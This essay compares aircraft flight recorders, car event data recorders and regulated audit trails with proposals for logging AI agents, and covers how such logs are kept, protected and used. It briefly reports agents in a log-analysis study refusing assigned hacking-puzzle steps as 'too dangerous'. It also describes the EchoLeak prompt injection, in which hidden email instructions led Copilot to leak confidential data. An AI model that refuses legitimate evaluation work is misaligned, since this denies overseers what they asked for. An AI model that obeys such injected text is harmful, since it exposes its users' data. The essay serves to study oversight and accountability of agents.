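# Flight Recorders and Regulated-Industry Records as Models for Logging AI Agents

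## What flight recorders and audit trails are

A flight recorder is a crash-protected device that stores measurements and sounds from an aircraft so that investigators can work out why it crashed. An audit trail is a time-stamped list of who created, changed, deleted or viewed a record. Regulators of securities trading, drug making and health care rely on audit trails to check work they did not watch. Proposals to fit AI agents with a "black box" borrow from both. Flight recorders and audit trails developed separately, for different readers, so a designer who needs one but copies the other will keep the wrong data.

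### AI agents and their logs

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can act over many steps with little human direction. It acts through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a web browser or a command line. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To count as an agent, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, choose among its tools, and change things on a computer as well as read them.

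People want a record of what an agent does mainly because it can change things. A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its answer, as Staufer and colleagues point out, while an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website. The person who instructed the agent may not have seen any of the steps in between. An agent log is the stored record of those steps. It contains the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results, often with timestamps and error codes, and sometimes with the model's written reasoning.

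*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what a log adds. The researchers set agents a series of hacking puzzles, and the agents scored unexpectedly low. The scores alone did not show whether an agent was unable to solve a puzzle or would not try. When the researchers read a sample of the transcripts, they found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words like "sorry" caught a few refusals but missed others, because the models phrased them in many different ways. The log contained the explanation, but someone still had to look for it in a database of 1,247 transcripts.

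Commercial products vary in how much of this they show. Ten of the 30 agents in the index showed detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. These counts come from public documents as of the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers, so they reflect only what companies disclose. Some companies may log much more privately.

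Proposals for agent records tend to combine many requirements. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record that starts before the agent acts, with its objectives, permissions and configuration, and then covers every action, tool use and human intervention. People would use the record to monitor the agent, inspect its decisions, reconstruct what happened and audit the outcome. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "traceable identity" and "auditability" among its principles for managing agents. The older industries mostly kept reconstruction and auditing separate, using flight recorders for the first and audit trails for the second.

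### Recorders: sensing a machine and its operator

Large commercial aircraft carry two recorders. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores the aircraft's measurements and control positions. US rules require newly built aircraft to record at least 88 parameters, including time, altitude, airspeed and heading, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Many aircraft record far more. A new Boeing 737-800 records over 1,500 parameters and an Airbus A380 more than 2,800, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Flight recorders* (2020). The FDR keeps at least the last 25 hours of operation in a loop buffer, where new data overwrite the oldest.

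The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores the last hours of sound in the cockpit. It has four channels: one for each pilot's microphone, one for another crew member's, and one for a microphone that picks up the whole cockpit. Investigators can often work out engine speed, or when a system failed, from the background noise on this last channel. The standard recording length was two hours in 2020, and regulators have since begun to raise it to 25.

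Nobody listens to a CVR during normal operations. After an accident in the United States, investigators take both recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. A committee then listens to the audio and writes a transcript. The committee usually includes the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, the regulator and the pilots' union, so the parties who might dispute the transcript help to write it. Federal law forbids the NTSB to release the audio itself.

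A car's event data recorder (EDR) records much less than a flight recorder, saving only a few seconds of data around a crash. *Event Data Recorders* (2023), a regulation from the US road safety agency NHTSA, excludes audio and video from its legal definition. The car keeps recent readings in temporary memory and overwrites them continuously. If its speed changes by 8 km/h or more within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag fires, the system copies the readings into permanent memory. They cover speed, throttle and braking before the impact, and the change in velocity during it, sampled 100 times a second. The regulation's stated purpose is to help crash investigators and to show how well safety equipment performed. It sets a format for cars that have an EDR but does not require any car to have one.

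### Audit trails: documenting business acts

An audit trail comes from the software people work in, not from sensors. The software writes an entry whenever someone does something that matters, such as when a trader cancels an order, a chemist reprocesses a test result or a nurse opens a patient's chart. In draft guidance for drug makers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for trails that are secure, computer-generated and time-stamped. FDAnews' *Draft Guidance Seeks to Clarify Basics of Data Integrity* reports that the trail should permit "reconstruction of the course of events" by which someone created, modified or deleted an electronic record.

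Audit trails, like flight recorders, let people reconstruct what happened, but companies are expected to review audit trails as part of their routine work. The FDA's draft guidance told companies to review the trail of changes to critical data with each record, before giving the record final approval. The final version is somewhat looser. According to *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised*, if the manufacturing rules say how often a company must review certain data, it must review the audit trail equally often. Otherwise, the company sets the interval based on its knowledge of the process and a risk assessment.

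The supervisor does all this reading because of an ordinary suspicion that the company is "testing into compliance", which means testing with the aim of getting a particular result or overcoming a bad one. The same FDA draft prohibits this practice. An audit trail that keeps the discarded results might reveal it, which no single test result would.

| | Recorders (FDR, CVR, EDR) | Audit trails (trading, medicines, health records) |
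|---|---|---|
| What writes the record | Sensors and microphones fitted to the machine | The software in which staff do their work |
| Who reads it | Accident investigators and crash researchers | Internal reviewers, compliance staff, inspectors |
| How often | Rarely, after a crash | Routinely, on a schedule or before approval |
| What for | To explain an accident and prevent the next one | To check that people followed the rules |

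The division has exceptions. Many airliners also carry a quick access recorder, which records in the same way as the FDR but has no armour, so that staff can download its data easily. Grossi (2006), the NTSB's specialist in flight data recorders, notes in the history *Aviation Recorder Overview* that most early quick access recorders stored far more parameters than the mandatory FDR. Digital recording made it practical for airlines to study data from flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

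An agent log fits both categories for a different reason. When an agent cancels an order, the entry documents a business act, as an audit trail would. The inputs and intermediate steps that led to the cancellation are closer to what an FDR holds. One file can contain both, but someone checking every cancellation will need different information from it than someone trying to explain one disaster.

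### The invention and the first mandates

Accounts of the flight recorder usually begin with David Warren, a fuel chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne. In the early 1950s, several Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed with no clear cause, and Warren's laboratory joined the investigation. He had seen a pocket-sized recorder at a trade fair that stored sound on steel wire. According to eMelbourne's *Black Box Flight Recorder*, he circulated a report in 1954 entitled "A Device for Assisting Investigation into Aircraft Accidents". Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* describes his prototype, which held four hours of speech and eight hours of instrument readings on a continuous loop.

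In Australia, the civil aviation department saw little immediate use for the recorder, the air force expected "more expletives than explanations", and the pilots' federation said that no plane would take off "with Big Brother listening". Interest came from Britain in 1958, after a visiting official saw a demonstration. In June 1960, a Fokker Friendship crashed into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board, and the inquiry could not establish the cause.

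The inquiry's judge recommended continued research to develop a recorder, according to *The ARL "Black Box" Flight Recorder* (Sear, 2001), a thesis based on the laboratory's archives. Popular accounts credit him with more. Museums Victoria says he announced that Australian aircraft must carry voice and data recorders. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the successor to Warren's employer, says in *David Warren* that the judge strongly recommended them for all airliners. Sear found that it was the minister for civil aviation who went further, announcing in March 1961 that airliners would have to carry recorders by January 1963. As a concession to pilots, the recorders would have a device to erase the cockpit conversation after each safe flight. Australia thus became the first country to make voice recording compulsory.

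Sear also defends the officials whom later journalists mocked. Manufacturers would not develop the device unless the department required it, and the department would not require it until someone had shown that it worked. Warren did not blame the department either, because Australia had had so few accidents. Anyone proposing a mandatory recorder for a new technology is likely to face the same deadlock.

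Recorders that captured only instrument readings came earlier. US authorities ordered them twice in the 1940s and withdrew the order both times because no suitable device existed. Grossi dates the first practical crash-protected model to 1953 and the first lasting US rule to 1957. That rule required airliners above a certain weight that flew higher than 25,000 feet to record altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. A stylus scratched each trace into metal foil that moved about six inches an hour, so a whole accident could occupy a tenth of an inch, which investigators read through a microscope. Grossi judges that investigators could at best determine what had happened from such records, but not with much certainty why.

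Cockpit voice recorders (CVRs) helped investigators work out why accidents happened. After a feasibility study in 1960, US regulators required CVRs on turbine-powered airliners by July 1966 and on large pressurised piston aircraft by January 1967. Each recorder had to keep the last 30 minutes of conversation and stop in a crash, so that it would not record over the evidence.

The list of required data grew slowly after that. A 1972 rule required many more parameters, but only for aircraft types certified after September 1969. The Boeing 727 and 737 were older designs, so even newly built ones could fly under the 1957 list until the late 1980s. Investigators repeatedly asked for more parameters, but the regulator kept objecting to the cost. The full 88 parameters became compulsory only for aircraft built after August 2002.

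### Surviving the crash

The first FDRs sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where impact and fire often ruined them. The original US standard required a recorder to withstand a shock of 100 g (100 times the acceleration of gravity) and a flame of 1,100 °C over half its surface for 30 minutes. In the 1960s regulators raised the shock requirement to 1,000 g and had recorders moved towards the tail. The current requirement is 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds.

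The other tests address particular ways that recorders can lose data. Magnetic-tape recorders passed the fierce half-hour fire test but failed in wreckage that smouldered for much longer, so the modern standard adds ten hours at 260 °C. It also includes a crushing load of 5,000 pounds, a weight dropped onto a quarter-inch spike, and water pressure equal to a depth of 20,000 feet. The NTSB gives the duration of the 1,100 °C fire test as 30 minutes, while the Transportation Safety Board of Canada gives one hour. Grossi lists both and attributes the longer one to a European test procedure. The "black box" is orange and has a locator beacon that transmits under water.

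Armour cannot protect data that was never recorded. Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in September 1998 with 229 people aboard, and both recorders had stopped nearly six minutes before impact. Recorders drew their power from the aircraft, and had failed this way before because of it. After the crash, US and Canadian investigators asked for a separate power supply that would run the voice recorder for ten more minutes.

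Investigators can sometimes use a simpler record when flight recorder data is lost. When a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand in May 1991, fire destroyed the FDR tape. Investigators removed memory chips from the engine controllers, which stored fault messages for maintenance crews and had no crash protection. The chips held messages from the last 390 hours of operation, including details of the thrust reverser that had deployed in flight.

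### The decisions that any recorder forces

The designer of a recorder for an aeroplane or an agent must first settle its purpose, because explaining a rare accident and checking daily work require different data. The device can record continuously or save data only when something triggers it, and someone must choose how long to keep the data. Warren chose four hours, the first American rule for voice recorders required 30 minutes, and carmakers chose a few seconds. The designer must also decide how closely to record the operator. Pilots and investigators have fought over cameras much as they once fought over microphones.

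When many parties act at once, the record also has to show which of them acted and in what order. Securities regulators have had to work out how to do this for trading algorithms. They have also had to decide how records are stored, including whether a firm they supervise may hold the only copy of the evidence about itself. Makers of medicines have spent the longest on reliability, meaning whether a reader can trust a record to be complete and accurate years later. Tampering is a separate problem, and is especially serious when the people being recorded can reach the device. The road haulage industry has faced this problem for decades with the tachograph, which records a lorry's speed and its driver's hours of work and rest.

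The remaining decisions are about who can have the record afterwards and how they can use it. Pilots accepted microphones on the condition that the law would limit how the recordings could be used. With cars, people have argued over who owns the data, because it is stored in one person's vehicle but may be evidence for someone else. In hospitals, a patient who sues may ask for the log of everyone who opened or altered the chart, so a log that the hospital kept for its own supervisors can become evidence against it.

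## Setting the purpose: black box proposals for robots and AI agents

People have proposed black boxes for robots and AI agents for several purposes, and they have copied some parts of the flight recorder more readily than others.

### The ethical black box

The robot proposals came first. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an FDR, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states. Alan Winfield is a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE), and Marina Jirotka is a computer scientist at Oxford. They argued that the record would be critical to finding out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. In UWE Bristol's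 *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield says the law should require the device in all robots and "some AIs".

The word "ethical" mostly refers to the duty to fit the box. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues explain in a footnote to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) that it would be unethical not to have one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) uses the word more literally. If engineers program a robot with ethical rules, the box would store the successive states of the component that applies them, so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

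Winfield and colleagues list, for example, what the box would record for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The box would keep compressed camera images and sound, touches on the robot's screen, the commands to each motor and the resulting joint positions, the robot's speech, its battery level, its internet connection and its location. It should also store the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. For spoken commands, it would ideally keep both the raw audio and the speech recogniser's transcript, so that an investigator could check whether the robot had recognised the command correctly.

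The same paper works through an imaginary investigation. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the flat's sensors, and that its own sensors were producing errors. The cleaner tells the investigators that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex asked her to. The disinfectant has probably damaged the robot's sensors. The investigators can test each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would have been the same without it. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall, and recommend adding a backup connection and no longer cleaning the robot with disinfectant.

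No data log would have recorded the disinfectant. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues accept this point in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*. They treat the whole investigation process as the safety mechanism, with the box contributing evidence. That process barely existed for robots. Aviation has had national investigation agencies since 1915, but in 2020 Winfield and colleagues knew of no framework for investigating accidents with social robots, meaning those that work among people.

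### The draft open standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard, which anyone may read and implement for free. The box contains one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. A second record, the index, gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others are "robot data" records, which can hold sensor readings, motor positions, camera frames, sound clips, users' commands and the robot's decisions.

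Every record includes a date and a time in milliseconds from the box's clock. Robot data records also include the time on the robot's clock, in case the two disagree. The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and commands whenever they occur. The box stores records in a loop buffer whose length depends on available memory, with no minimum number of hours. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

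Much of what an investigator would want is optional. The only required fields in a robot data record are the record's size, date and time, the robot's own time, and a checksum, a short code that the software calculates from the record's contents. Manufacturers may leave out the robot's decisions, or include them without reasons. They also choose what each decision code means, so logs from two compliant robots could be impossible to compare without the manufacturers' lists of codes.

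The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which would reveal accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match. In 2020 the researchers had imagined a rugged, secure unit, but the draft covers only software. It also has no clause on who may read the box or for what purpose. On his blog, Winfield (2022) invited comments on this first draft and promised further versions.

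### The staged accidents

Jirotka and Winfield's five-year project RoboTIPS tested the box by staging accidents and asking people to investigate them. The team prepared with online interviews in which participants imagined coming upon an accident and gave evidence about it. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes the box's data as another form of witness testimony, for investigators to weigh alongside people's accounts.

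RoboTIPS (2025) reports a pilot in April 2022 and a full event that July, both using a Pepper as a care robot. At the full event, five volunteers acted out the accident, and two investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety, then correctly identified the robot's part in it. In the June 2023 scenario, a software virus had changed a robot dog's behaviour, distressing a girl who had become attached to it. The team staged only the investigation for ethical and practical reasons, and the investigators again found the cause.

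The best documented trial took place in February 2024. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, had student volunteers act out a story set in a warehouse. Paul, who wears a powered exoskeleton to lift boxes, gets into a scuffle with his colleague Mike, who falls. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box drops on his face. The black box sampled twelve values once a second and sent them to a laptop. The two investigators did not know that the team had planned to cut the exoskeleton's power at the moment of the second accident.

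The investigators found that all the values had gone to zero when Paul fell, and concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that he had not. But a fault that day had kept the muscle sensor readings out of the box, so they had little confidence in that inference.

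The debriefing revealed that a record full of zeros could also mean that the black box itself had failed, so Winfield and colleagues go too far in calling the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss. Because of this ambiguity, they recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and asked for software that could plot or replay them. They wished they had looked at the data before interviewing the witnesses, but warned that a data log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

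These trials were very small. The exoskeleton trial involved five volunteers and two investigators, with one day for both the accident and the investigation. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework, and one of the paper's authors played the manufacturer's expert. RoboTIPS does not report any team investigating the same accident without the box, so the trials cannot establish how much it improved the findings. They are more useful for exposing practical faults, such as the missing sensor data and the ambiguous zeros.

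### Proposals for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) begins with the possible causes of an incident. The developers may have trained or built the agent badly. Its task, tools or sources may have misled it, or it may have overlooked or misunderstood information it had. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs a full log of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any web pages or emails the agent read, the inputs and outputs of the software around the model, the model's written reasoning, and the agent's actions. The investigator also needs a history of changes to the system and details of the tools, including any errors they returned.

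Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. The assistant may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories do not show which explanation is right. The model's written reasoning would help to determine this, although they caution that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

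Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an unspecified default period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. Companies could keep logs for longer from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. Anthropic had a similar policy in May 2025, storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies.

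Two designs from 2026 concentrate on whether an outsider can trust the log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, have in mind disputes in which the operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, may want to rewrite history. For every action, their recorder stores eight things:

- the action that the model proposed
- the automatic policy checks on it and their verdicts
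- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had used
- the versions of the software
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The recorder calculates a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the entry changes, and puts it into the next entry. Changing an old entry therefore breaks the chain of hashes. The recorder also groups entries into batches and combines the hashes in each batch *t* into a single value, M_t. It hashes M_t together with the previous batch's final value, R_{t−1}, to get R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}). It then publishes R_t, which is only 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain without revealing the log's contents. If the operator later changes the batch, its value will no longer match the published one.

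In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. It detected all the edits, deletions, reorderings and forked histories introduced, with no false alarms. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. The fixed fields also made the log easier to search. A search for the decisions of automatic safety checks returned only relevant results, whereas only about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant.

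The other design, described in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), is open-source software that packs each agent run into a sealed "capsule" of files. The operator can replay the run with recorded responses in place of live services, compare it with another run, or export a signed bundle for an auditor. *NovaFabric* reports many counts, including 16,721 test functions, but no new experiments. Seyedkazemi Ardebili evaluated an earlier release in a separate paper and has not repeated the evaluation since changing how the software seals and replays runs. Tests of the code cannot show whether an investigator could use the software to explain an accident.

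Neither recorder guarantees a complete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue if recording fails. This is sensible for a business that depends on the agent, and aircraft also keep flying when their recorders fail. Investigators could tell that Swissair 111's recorders had stopped six minutes before the crash, but an agent's action that never reached the recorder may leave no visible gap in the log.

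Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, raises a more basic objection to signed logs, comparing them to a logbook that the crew write themselves. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. If an operator promises to run a model that auditors have examined but secretly substitutes another, the log could still carry valid signatures, because a signature shows which key signed the log, not which model was running.

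Sokolov's remedy is to add a security chip, which produces evidence that the operator cannot rewrite. The chip measures the software that the machine loads, ideally including the model, and signs the measurement together with a hash of the logged outcome. An independent checker then compares the measurement with the expected one. In a small test, the procedure accepted an unmodified system and flagged a changed model measurement, a reused old measurement and a forged outcome. However, the chip was emulated in software, the log was synthetic, and a stand-in value represented the model. As Sokolov says, the test shows that the procedure can work, not that real hardware would be secure. Users of a real version would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

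Aviation investigations are less independent of interested parties than his analogy suggests, since those parties help transcribe cockpit recordings. But the NTSB already has custody of the recorder by then, and none of these designs gives an outside body similar custody of an agent's log.

### Which features the proposals copy

The table compares the proposals with six features of flight recorders. "Protected storage" includes methods that reveal tampering without preventing it. "Partly" under "common format" means that a proposal lists what a record should contain, uses its own format or calls for a standard, but doesn't supply a format that rival makers could share.

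| Proposal | Continuous capture | Protected storage | Independent maker | Independent reader | Use limits | Common format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues, 2020 framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Winfield and colleagues, 2022 draft standard | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Ezell and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
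| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Sokolov | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

The proposals most often lack use limits, the legal rules that bar a record from certain purposes, such as discipline or prosecution. Independent readers are missing less often, although both depend on laws and institutions more than on engineering. The 2020 framework comes closest to setting use limits, because it presents aviation's separation of learning from blame as an example to follow. Most of the proposals are engineering papers, where there was little reason to draft laws.

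In every proposal, investigators, auditors or other outsiders are meant to read the records, but they usually need the operator's help. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the operator holds the keys to the encrypted entries, and in NovaFabric, the operator exports the bundle. Ezell and colleagues want developers to hand over logs on request, but say that this would currently be voluntary. Only Sokolov gives an independent manufacturer a part in producing the evidence, and even in his design the operator's own software writes the log.

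### Learning, supervision, proof or liability

Someone commissioning a recorder has to decide whether it is for learning from accidents, supervising daily work, proving to an outsider what happened, or settling who is liable. The ethical black box has always had more than one of these purposes. Winfield and Jirotka wanted it to establish responsibility. In a report on a presentation of the draft standard to British parliamentarians, the Responsible Technology Institute at Oxford says that the box will ensure accountability and let manufacturers learn from errors. The draft adds debugging and answering users who ask a robot why it did something. The draft acknowledges that a robot would have to read its own box to answer, which breaks the rule that data flow only one way.

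Learning from an accident is especially hard to combine with assigning blame for it. Winfield and colleagues explain in the 2020 framework that information from a major air accident investigation may be used only to improve safety. Airlines keep their safety teams apart from line management so that staff will speak openly. In the story of Rose's fall, the investigators learned about the disinfectant because the cleaner described her routine. She might have said less if they could have passed her answers to her employer or an insurer.

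The agent proposals differ on what to log. Ezell and colleagues want to include the model's written reasoning because it may help explain an incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and versions, it may expose private or proprietary information, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. Both choices make sense, because an investigator can use an unreliable clue, while two companies in a dispute need a stable account of what the agent did and who approved it. A supervisor has less time than either and needs to find the few actions that broke a rule among thousands. The EU AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems are partly meant for this kind of monitoring.

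Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about legal consequences can discourage companies from documenting incidents and sharing what they know. A company that expects its agent log to be used as evidence against it has a reason to record less and delete the log sooner. A single log for every purpose is therefore likely to lack the details investigators need most. It would be better to keep a short record of actions and approvals for supervisors and courts, and a fuller one, with a legal limit on its use, for investigators.

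## Choosing when to record and how long to keep it

A detailed log is no use to an investigator if newer data overwrite it before anyone asks for it. The retention window is how long a record exists before newer data overwrite it or its owner may delete it. Until recently, US rules set this window at two hours for cockpit sound and five seconds for data from before a car crash. Regulators now consider both too short. People were slow to switch off the cockpit recorder after an incident, and the events that led to a car crash often began more than five seconds before it.

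### How recorders keep or lose data

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) starts when the aircraft powers up and records in a loop, overwriting its oldest audio. A two-hour recorder therefore holds the last two hours during which it had power, including any time the aircraft was parked with its systems on. Recording normally ends when a serious accident cuts the power or the crew switch the recorder off after landing, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). A crash that cuts the power thus preserves the recording, but after a milder incident someone has to remember to switch the recorder off before the relevant audio is overwritten.

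An event data recorder (EDR) in a car uses triggered capture, which means it saves data permanently only when a defined event occurs. Under the US regulation, 49 CFR Part 563, that event is either a speed change of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or the deployment of an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. The EDR then has to copy its readings into permanent memory quickly, because temporary memory loses its contents without power. Capacitors hold a small reserve of electricity to power the copying in case the crash has cut off the battery. The EDR also records whether it saved the complete file.

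The rules for keeping saved data depend on whether an airbag deployed. If a front airbag deploys, NHTSA requires the EDR to lock the crash data permanently. The same applies to side airbags if the car records sideways changes in speed. The EDR has to store only two lesser events. If both spaces are full, the manufacturer can choose whether the EDR overwrites an older event in which no airbag deployed or doesn't record the new one.

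Nobody has to stop an EDR, so a delay in noticing the crash doesn't matter. But its designer has to decide in advance what counts as a crash. A change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds is an average deceleration of about 1.5 g, more than an ordinary car's brakes can produce. The regulation therefore doesn't require the car to save anything when a driver brakes hard and stops just short of a pedestrian.

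### Why five seconds was too short

NHTSA proposed eight seconds of pre-crash data in 2004, but settled on five in 2006 after public comments. It wanted enough data to reconstruct a crash without overloading the event data recorder's processor and risking the loss of all the data. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 139 metres in five seconds.

In 2015, Congress told NHTSA to find out how much pre-crash data investigators needed, and the agency hired researchers at Virginia Tech. They studied rear-end, intersection and road-departure crashes, which together make up about 70% of passenger vehicle crashes. NHTSA reported in its December 2024 rule that five seconds of data did not include the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of the rear-end crashes, 64% of the intersection crashes and 88% of the road departures.

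The researchers then used recordings of everyday driving to measure how long drivers' actions lasted. To cover 90% of cases, a recorder would need 12.3 seconds for rear-end conflicts and between 16.0 and 18.6 seconds for intersections, depending on the number of lanes. It would need only 6.0 seconds for road departures, which seems inconsistent with the earlier finding that five seconds missed 88% of cases, possibly because the everyday recordings showed drivers who drifted out of their lane and recovered, and drivers who crash may behave differently. NHTSA chose 20 seconds mostly because of intersections, since 12.3 seconds would have been enough without them.

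The new rule also raises the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten. At 100 km/h, the recording now covers 556 metres of travel, with readings 2.8 metres apart instead of 13.9. Actions that take less than half a second, such as briefly stamping on the wrong pedal, could fall between two of the old readings. For each measurement, such as speed or braking, the EDR must store about 200 values instead of about ten.

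NHTSA estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. Manufacturers and suppliers replied that memory was only part of the cost. A longer record takes longer to copy, so it may need larger capacitors, which may require a new circuit board and housing, and perhaps new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that the changes needed little more than software and a small amount of memory.

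The rule was due to take effect in September 2027, but NHTSA postponed it in May 2026. From 1 September 2028, 25% of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with EDRs must comply, and the share rises by 25 percentage points each year to 100% on 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

NHTSA gave way partly because no US rule requires a car to have an EDR. A manufacturer that could not redesign its recorder in time could lawfully have switched it off, leaving investigators with no recorder data. The agency also could not estimate how many lives the longer recordings would save, so it had little with which to justify the manufacturers' costs. A demanding standard for an optional agent log would carry the same risk that companies will stop logging.

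### Recordings lost after near misses

On 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 was cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco but lined up with the taxiway beside it, where several aircraft were waiting. It descended below 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing away. No one was hurt and nothing was damaged. According to Global News' *Important evidence erased after Air Canada jets near miss at San Francisco*, officials did not hear about the incident until 9 July, and the aircraft flew for more than ten hours between 8 and 10 July. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the airline recognised how serious the event was only after the recording had been overwritten.

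Whether a recording survives is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let *W* be the retention window, *p* the length of the period that investigators care about, and *d* the time for which the recorder keeps running after that period ends. The whole period survives only if

*d* + *p* ≤ *W*.

For flight 759, *d* was more than ten hours and *W* was two. A 25-hour recorder would have preserved half an hour of interesting sound as long as *d* was no more than 24.5 hours. The recording of the approach would probably have survived, although powered time on the ground would also have counted towards *d*.

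The investigators still identified several serious safety problems. But they had no direct evidence of how the pilots had coordinated, what they had noticed or how tired they sounded.

In the best known recent case, everyone knew at once that something had gone wrong. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The cabin lost pressure at about 17:12, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The aircraft's CVR kept only the last two hours of sound, so someone had to stop it by about 19:12 to preserve the recording of the blowout. Under the airline's manual, the crew should have pulled the recorder's circuit breaker once they had secured the aircraft, but they did not. By the time maintenance staff came to pull it,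 the recorder had overwritten the flight. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called the incident "a very chaotic event" in Free Malaysia Today's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines cockpit voice recorder* (2024).

The pilots had put on oxygen masks, and the captain and a flight attendant repeatedly failed to reach each other over the intercom. Without the recording, the NTSB could not tell whether anything besides the noise had caused the problem, so it did not know whether the remedy was different equipment, a different procedure or better training.

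Recorders have overwritten evidence in many other cases. The FAA's rule mentions a 2018 NTSB report that listed 14 such events between 2003 and 2018, as well as further cases in which the aircraft had flown on for more than two hours. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2024) put the total in that earlier work at 33, not counting Air Canada 759. The letter also listed 14 new investigations since 2018, including seven serious runway incursions in 2023, in which an aircraft or vehicle was on a runway when it should not have been. By June 2025, the NTSB had extended the newer list to 22.

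The lists do not show how often crews save recordings, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of loss. The NTSB also does not know in every case how long the recorder kept running, so a 25-hour window might not have saved every recording. But in most of the events on the newer list, the aircraft could still fly or taxi, so nothing cut the power.

Regulators wrote the early rules for CVRs with crashes in mind, but fatal airline crashes have become rare. AIAA's *NTSB Calls For Cockpit Voice Recorder Upgrades* (2018) reports that John DeLisi, then the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said investigators now had more time for close calls, and that a longer recording would give people more time "to recognize what happened". As an industry gets safer, its investigators learn more from near misses, which are the events a loop buffer is worst at preserving.

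### Stopping the recorder or enlarging it

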